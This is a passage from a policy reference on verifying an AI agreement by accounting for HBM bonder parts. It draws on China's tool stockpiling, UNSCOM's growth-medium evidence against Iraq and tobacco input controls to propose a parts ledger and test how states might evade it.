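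Even very large machines are hard to count. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* covers a 2026 estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, of the lithography machines that Chinese firms bought from the Dutch maker ASML. The group estimates that they bought about 90 of one model in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Tom's Hardware could not reconstruct these numbers from ASML's accounts, and it is unclear how many of the advanced machines are running. Nozzles are far smaller purchases than these machines, which cost over $70 million each on average, so a plant's stock of nozzles would be much harder to establish from public accounts.

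| When | What Chinese firms bought | Reported amount | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Consumable parts for SMIC | More than a year's supply | Unnamed sources described it that autumn |
| Early 2023 | Materials and components | Several warehouses at one firm | Sources described it while machine imports had been falling |
| October 2023 | Chipmaking machines | $4.3 billion of imports in a month | Customs data showed the rise but not the use |
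| 2024 | HBM | 13 million stacks in total | Press reports in August 2024, an estimate in September 2025 |
| 2024 to 2025 | ASML lithography machines | About 179 of one model | High Chinese sales at ASML, but no exact count |

Chinese firms still have reasons to stockpile. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would restrict spare parts and servicing for machines that CXMT, SMIC and three other Chinese companies already own. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would also give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in about a month, so 150 days would give buyers plenty of time to stockpile small parts such as nozzles. Buyers could also take negotiations over an AI agreement as a warning to stockpile.

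### Telling a stockpile from growth

CXMT's purchases show how hard it is to separate stockpiling from growth. Patel and colleagues say CXMT stockpiled "years of tools" in 2024 because it expected the United States to add it to the Entity List, which didn't happen. But CXMT was also expanding. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that its total capacity will grow from about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to roughly 350,000 at the end of 2026. They expect its HBM capacity to rise from about 5,000 wafers a month to nearly 30,000.

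If this forecast is right, CXMT's use of HBM nozzles and collets could grow about sixfold in a year without any stockpiling. A monitor who saw the company's orders rise sevenfold or eightfold would struggle to tell how many of the extra parts were being stored, especially since new lines also need a first set of parts.

A later fall in orders is also ambiguous. China's share of ASML's system sales dropped from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, possibly because Chinese firms had bought machines early. But Fortune (2025) reported that Beijing was also encouraging chipmakers to use domestic equipment, which would reduce imports even without stockpiling.

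Materials with a short shelf life offer a better test. If a plant's nozzle and film deliveries both double and stay high for more than six months, the plant is probably growing, because it can't store the film for longer than that. If nozzle deliveries double while film deliveries stay the same, it is more likely building a reserve of nozzles, though a faulty batch that wears out early would produce the same pattern. For CXMT, which reportedly plans to use MR-MUF, the monitor would have to compare nozzle deliveries with those of moulding compound instead of film.

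## Checking declared output against parts: precedents and a possible scheme

In 1995 UN inspectors concluded that Iraq had probably made biological weapons in secret, largely because it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. A weapons plant uses up growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria grow, much as an HBM line uses up film.

### Growth medium in Iraq

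The inspectors worked for the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to verify Iraq's disarmament. Iraq told them it had only ever done basic military research in biology, with a staff of ten. Late in 1994, according to the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM discovered that a government purchasing agency had imported growth medium for Iraq's Ministry of Health. In December UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about such sales. JTA, a Jewish news agency, relayed a newspaper account that Israel had supplied papers documenting the sale of 10 tons of medium by Oxoid, a British company.

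UNSCOM set out the figures in an April 1995 report attached to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The agency had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of medium in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Hospitals normally get medium in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The few types the agency bought suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin and did not include those that hospitals use most.

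Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. Inspectors found 22 tons still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tons to regional hospitals, and that rioters had later destroyed all of it along with the records. But it had never tried to resupply those hospitals from the 22 tons, and it admitted that it had "recreated" the documents it offered as proof of delivery. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

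UNSCOM reported a high risk that Iraq had bought these supplies, and used some of them, for weapons. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial on 17 August, ten days after General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan. The United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) reports that Iraq then said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The purchasing evidence helped to produce the first admission, but Iraq made the fuller one only after a senior official defected.

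### Why the inference worked, and where it stopped

Even a large error in the figure for hospital use could not have explained the discrepancy. If hospitals had used ten times as much medium as Iraq declared, they would still have used only about 10 tons in five years, a quarter of the 1988 shipment. UNSCOM also had sellers' records, which Iraq could not alter. The only civilian use Iraq could claim for the medium was in hospitals, whose needs were small and easy to check.

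Someone monitoring HBM output would have a much smaller discrepancy to detect. Suppose the plant in the earlier examples builds 5 million stacks a year with 600 nozzles, but its government declares only 3.5 million. The plant uses about 1.4 times as many nozzles as the declaration implies, whereas Iraq bought at least 39 times as much medium as its hospitals could have used before it expired. The extra nozzles would also look exactly like the ones the plant needs for its declared output.

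Iraq's purchases showed that it had a biological weapons programme, but not how large the programme was. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate report, quotes an intelligence estimate that Iraq admitted making 30,000 litres of concentrated agents, but that UNSCOM thought its production of anthrax and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times higher than it claimed. According to UNSCOM's last major report, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the peptone, a nutrient, that Iraq failed to account for could have produced more than 7,500 litres of another agent. Iraq had declared 340 litres of that agent. The peptone therefore set an upper limit 22 times the declared amount, but it could not show how much Iraq had actually made.

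In July 1995 inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated its figures for agent production and medium use to explain the missing 17 tons. An HBM plant could similarly misstate how long its parts last. If it claimed that its nozzles last for 70,000 bonds instead of 100,000, 600 nozzles would exactly match a declared output of 3.5 million stacks.

UNSCOM could set a firmer limit when it counted parts that stay in the product. Iraq said it had made 1,550 R-400 bombs, but inspectors couldn't account for about 500 that it claimed to have destroyed, because too little of them was left. The inspectors therefore asked what had happened to the bombs' parachute tail sections, which would show the largest number of bombs Iraq could have made. Film gives a similar limit for HBM because it stays in the finished stack, unlike nozzles.

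An AI agreement is unlikely to give inspectors the powers UNSCOM had, which the Security Council imposed on Iraq at the end of a war. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, wrote in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the authority to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections.

### Filters, papers and cigarette machines

Governments have also considered controlling illegal cigarette production through its supplies. A protocol to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) calls for research on "key inputs", those that are essential to making tobacco products, identifiable and open to effective control. An earlier WHO FCTC paper reported that no comprehensive study had examined whether any input met these criteria. The study that followed, WHO FCTC's *Evidence-based research*, draws on a literature review and interviews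 in eight countries to identify four key inputs: tobacco leaf, filters, cigarette papers and manufacturing machinery.

Cigarette filter material is useful to track for some of the same reasons as NCF. Nearly all commercial cigarettes contain it, and a few companies control its production. Its raw material, cellulose acetate, is hard to monitor because many industries use it. Acetate tow, the fibre made from cellulose acetate, goes mainly into cigarettes and has its own customs code, so the study suggests it might be easier to track. HBM nozzles, by contrast, have no customs code of their own.

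The study found that rules on cigarette filters and papers were "sparse". Two countries have schemes that someone monitoring HBM output could learn from. One caps a factory's tobacco purchases at the amount its machines could process in the legal working week. The other, apparently the Philippines, makes factories report the inputs they receive and use and the cigarettes they produce. Tax officials compare these figures and investigate any mismatch.

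The study concludes that governments can control all four inputs effectively. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers chose countries that were willing to describe their systems and did not estimate hidden production or how much the controls reduced it. In one country, officials dismantled six to ten illegal factories a year between 2021 and 2023, but the study doesn't report that input records led officials to any of them.

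Checking an AI agreement also differs from checking taxes because the government itself may be cheating. A tax office can license, fine or close the companies it checks, but a cheating government would control the factory, the customs service and any local suppliers.

### A parts ledger for HBM lines

No source seems to propose a way of accounting for bonder parts on HBM lines, so the scheme below is this reference's own. It is a ledger of every nozzle, collet and batch of bonding material that enters, is stored at or leaves each declared plant. It borrows from UNSCOM's monitoring system, in which inspectors listed equipment with both civilian and military uses and tracked each item until Iraq had consumed it, disposed of it or could no longer operate it.

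The state first declares how many stacks each plant makes and how high they are, along with the plant's bonders, bonding route and types of nozzle and collet. The monitor uses this declaration to decide which items to follow and which formula to use. Any unlisted bonder is a violation, whatever it produces. The state could evade this step by leaving out a production line or overstating how fast its parts wear out.

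Suppliers then mark each nozzle with a serial number and report what they deliver, which gives the monitor a figure that does not come from the state. But a buyer can lie to a supplier about where goods are going. Iraq falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, by naming a site other than the one where it would be used. It also falsified information about imports of spare parts for equipment at the same plant. Comparing each delivery with the chip plant's receipts would expose some diversions, but not if the plant signed for parts and then passed them on.

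Inspectors count the plant's spares at the start and end of each year, which removes the error from ordinary changes in inventory. If the counts and delivery records show that 600 nozzles have left the plant's stock, those nozzles must have worn out, broken or gone elsewhere. A plant could hide spares in an outside warehouse or move them ahead of the inspectors. Iraq kept 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons in shipping containers, which it moved repeatedly around Baghdad until 1996. Counting at every declared site on the same day would make this harder.

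To show that the 600 nozzles wore out, the plant hands in one used nozzle for each new one it takes from storage. This stops it from building a reserve out of new deliveries and from secretly regrinding old nozzles. If a nozzle shatters, the plant would have to hand in the pieces. The tobacco protocol similarly requires officials to supervise the destruction of cigarette machinery and its components.

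The obvious way around this rule is to hand in fakes. A plant could send 180 good nozzles to a secret line and return 180 cheap copies scratched to look worn. Iraq did something comparable when it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles. UNSCOM later found that Iraq had destroyed 83 and had inflated the number to conceal its own production of missile engines.

A laboratory therefore checks the serial numbers, ceramic and dimensions of a sample of the returned nozzles, and measures how far their faces have worn. If 180 of the 600 are fakes, a random sample of ten has only about a 3% chance of missing them all. Estimating how many bonds each genuine nozzle completed is much harder. Nobody appears to have published a curve relating wear to bonds, so the monitor would have to build one from nozzles with known histories. A plant could still distort the estimate by polishing a nozzle before returning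 it, or by discarding some nozzles early.

In the last step, the monitor estimates the number of stacks produced from the number of worn nozzles and compares the result with the declared output. It repeats the calculation with collets and film, because a plant that has altered one record may have missed another. The plant could blame a gap on a bad batch of nozzles or on work for other products, so the agreement should set in advance how large a gap triggers an inspection.

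### A declared plant that under-reports by 30%

The plant that builds 5 million stacks declares only 3.5 million. The declared output should wear out 420 nozzles, but the ledger shows 600. Whether the monitor can act on the difference depends mainly on the calibration error in its estimate of nozzle life.

Suppose the monitor orders an inspection only if its estimate exceeds the declaration by more than twice the expected error. If the errors follow a bell curve, this rule would flag about 2% of honest plants. The table gives the chance of flagging a dishonest one. Its first two error figures come from the earlier examples, in which part life was measured at the plant itself and at another plant, respectively.

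| Error of the estimate | Hides 10% of output | Hides 30% | Hides 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% (part life measured at this plant) | 52% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 16% (measured at another plant) | 12% | 68% | 98% |
| 30% (poorly known) | 7% | 34% | 75% |

The monitor would thus almost certainly catch this plant using the ledger if inspectors had measured nozzle life there, and would probably catch it if they had measured nozzle life elsewhere. Checking again the next year would add little, because the monitor would be using the same figure for part life, which might be wrong.

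These odds assume that the plant records all 600 nozzles in the ledger. A more careful plant would order only 420 and make up the difference. It could run each nozzle for about 143,000 bonds instead of 100,000, and the monitor would then have to notice the extra wear or find the extra bonds in the machine logs. Or it could fit 180 nozzles from a local workshop or an old reserve and never hand them in.

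The monitor can best detect unregistered nozzles with a surprise visit. If these nozzles do 30% of the work, about 12 of the plant's 40 bond heads carry one at any time. An inspector who checks the serial numbers on five heads chosen at random has an 85% chance of finding at least one unregistered nozzle. The plant could defeat this check by copying serial numbers, or by changing the nozzles while the inspector waits at the gate, which would be easier on a bonder that swaps them automatically. Quick access to the machines therefore matters more than accurate accounts for catching a careful cheat.

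On the film route, the plant also has to hide some of its film. If 5 million stacks take 50 kilometres, 3.5 million take 35, so the plant needs another 15 kilometres a year from a source outside the ledger. Film is much harder to make locally than nozzles, and a reserve would last only about six months.

### An undeclared plant with local suppliers

Now suppose the state has two plants. It declares one, which makes 2 million stacks a year with 240 foreign nozzles, and reports that plant's output truthfully. The other secretly makes 3 million stacks a year with local collets, heaters and bonding materials, and 360 nozzles from a local workshop.

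The ledger for the declared plant balances, with 240 nozzles delivered, 240 worn out and 2 million stacks built. The secret plant does not appear in it, because every entry comes from a declared site or a cooperating supplier, and the secret plant has no connection with either. Better measurements of part life would not reveal the plant. The ledger could do harm if years of balanced accounts made the monitor more confident in a declaration that omits 60% of the state's output.

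UNSCOM ran into the same limit with missiles. Using the foreign supplier's delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components, it considered that it had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles Iraq had imported. It could not verify what had happened to seven that Iraq had built itself. Iraq also tried to replace the imported supplies that had exposed it. It worked on making its own growth medium in the 1990s to get around sanctions, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which investigated its weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion.

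A secret bonding plant could be small. Three million 12-high stacks take 36 million bonds, which 3 to 10 bonders could complete in a year at the speeds used earlier. Satellites are unlikely to detect such a plant. Koopmanschap and Barten report that they reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and ten bonders would draw only a small fraction of that.

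The ledger becomes useful again if the secret plant needs even one foreign item. At Watlow's test life of 460,000 cycles, 36 million bonds would wear out about 78 heaters a year. A foreign heater maker would then be shipping them to a site with no declared bonders, or to a declared plant that needed fewer. UNSCOM planned its monitoring inside Iraq around technologies that Iraq had mastered, and its monitoring of imports around items that Iraq would have to buy abroad. For HBM, that would mean looking for collets and nozzles inside the country, and for film and fast heaters at the border.

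If the plant imports nothing, the monitor has to look at the memory wafers instead. At 500 usable chips per wafer, 3 million stacks take 72,000 wafers a year, or 6,000 a month. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that factories for advanced AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide. If the same is true of memory factories, the wafers must come from a known plant. But 6,000 wafers is only about 2% of CXMT's estimated monthly capacity at the end of 2025, and a plant could easily write off that many as scrap, so the monitor would have to count the wafers that go through the extra steps for vertical wiring.

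People who work at the plant could also reveal it. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. In Iraq, a defection led to the disclosure of what four years of inspections had missed. But a site with ten bonders employs far fewer people than a national weapons programme, so a monitor might wait a long time for an employee to talk.
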